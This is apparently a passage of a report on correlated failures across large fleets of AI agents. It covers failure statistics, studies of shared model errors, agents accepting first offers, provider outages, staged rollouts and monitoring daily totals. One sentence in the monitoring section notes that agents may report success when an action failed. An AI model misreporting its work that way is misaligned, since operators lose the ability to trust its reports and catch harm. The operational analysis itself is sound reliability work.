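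With 10,000 agents and q = 0.001, the average is 10 failures a day. The standard deviation is about 3 if failures are independent and about 32 if ρ is 0.01. Tests of a single agent can estimate q but not ρ.

The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 means many days with few failures and a few days with very many. For example, a system with about 7 failures on 99 days out of 100 and about 325 on the remaining day would fit these figures. An operator who watched that system for three months would have a 40% chance of seeing only days with about 7 failures, and might then hire too few people to handle a day with 325.

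If agents fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures shrinks relative to the average as the number of agents grows. Correlated failures limit this effect. If each agent has a 0.001 probability of failing and the correlation between any two agents' failures is 0.01, the standard deviation never falls below about three times the average, however many agents there are.

Studies of language models suggest that ρ is above zero, but they don't measure it for agents that act on services. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another answered multiple-choice questions. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared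 more errors, even when they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of the models' correlation may come from the questions, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong.

Neither result gives a value for ρ. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Forecast errors are also quite different from failed refunds. But even a correlation of 0.01, far below anything in these studies, is enough to produce the bad days described above.

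Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to the work of real agents. Twenty companies each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, which no company could have discovered from its own results. If the companies had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

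In the Microsoft market, all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If most customers' agents shared this habit, restaurants would have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their food. This is an inference, because Bansal and colleagues measured the agents' choices, not how real restaurants would respond.

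More options also led to worse purchases. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value as zero if the meal missed any requirement. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest agents that contacted more unsuitable restaurants received more poor early offers and accepted them.

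Agents that depend on the same provider can also fail together. On May 28, 2026, four GPT models in Copilot failed at once because the API serving them all had a fault. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) counts 51 days of major disruption at leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The count is based on user complaints, so it is only a rough measure of outages. An outage usually stops agents rather than making them act wrongly, but it can still leave many bookings half finished.

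### Gradual updates and a mix of models

An operator can limit shared failures by giving a new model version to a few agents first. If a faulty update would cause 325 failures a day among 10,000 agents, it would cause about three a day among 100. But a small trial reveals only large faults. At the normal rate, 100 agents have one failure every ten days, so it could take months to notice that the rate has doubled. A trial also doesn't protect against failures triggered by something outside the update, such as a website changing its date format for everyone. And an operator can run a trial only if it can choose when to switch versions.

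Using several models reduces the variation less than one might expect. The figures below assume 10,000 agents split equally between the models, q = 0.001 for every model, and ρ = 0.01 between agents that use the same model.

| Number of models | Correlation between agents on different models | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None to consider | 32 |
| 2 | 0 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 28 |
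| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 25 |

Kim and colleagues' results indicate that different models' failures are probably correlated, especially if the operator uses only the most accurate models. Each model also needs its own release test, and adding a less reliable one raises the average number of failures.

A mix of models is more useful against outages. GitHub got through the May 28 failure by moving traffic to models that still worked. On August 27, more than half of Copilot's requests to the Kimi K3 model failed at the peak, while requests to other models were unaffected. The backup should come from another provider, since four models behind one API can all fail at the same time. It also needs enough capacity for the extra traffic, or the switch will overload it.

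### Monitoring totals

Tallam (2026) warns in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that individually permitted actions can add up to harm. This can also happen when the actions are spread across many agents. If 10,000 agents each wrongly refund $20, every refund looks normal, but the total loss is $200,000.

An alarm on the daily total of failures can catch a bad day early. With an average of 10 independent failures a day, an alarm set at 20 would go off without cause about once every ten months. On a day with 325 failures spread evenly over 24 hours, it would go off after about an hour and a half.

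This assumes that someone notices each failure immediately, which is unlikely if an agent reports success. The operator should therefore also count effects that take no judgment to identify, such as money refunded, bookings cancelled and records deleted each hour. A holiday sale can also raise these numbers, so a person has to find out why the alarm went off before blaming the agents.

The operator should count failures separately for each kind of action. Suppose agents make 980,000 read requests and 20,000 changes in a day. If every read succeeds and every change fails, the overall error rate is only 2%. GitHub now tracks failed merges, reviews and comments separately for this reason.

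Some totals are visible only to the service. If 50 travel companies' agents each cancel 20 rooms at a hotel chain because they misread the same notice, each company sees only its own 20 cancellations, so the chain needs its own alarm to catch the total of 1,000.
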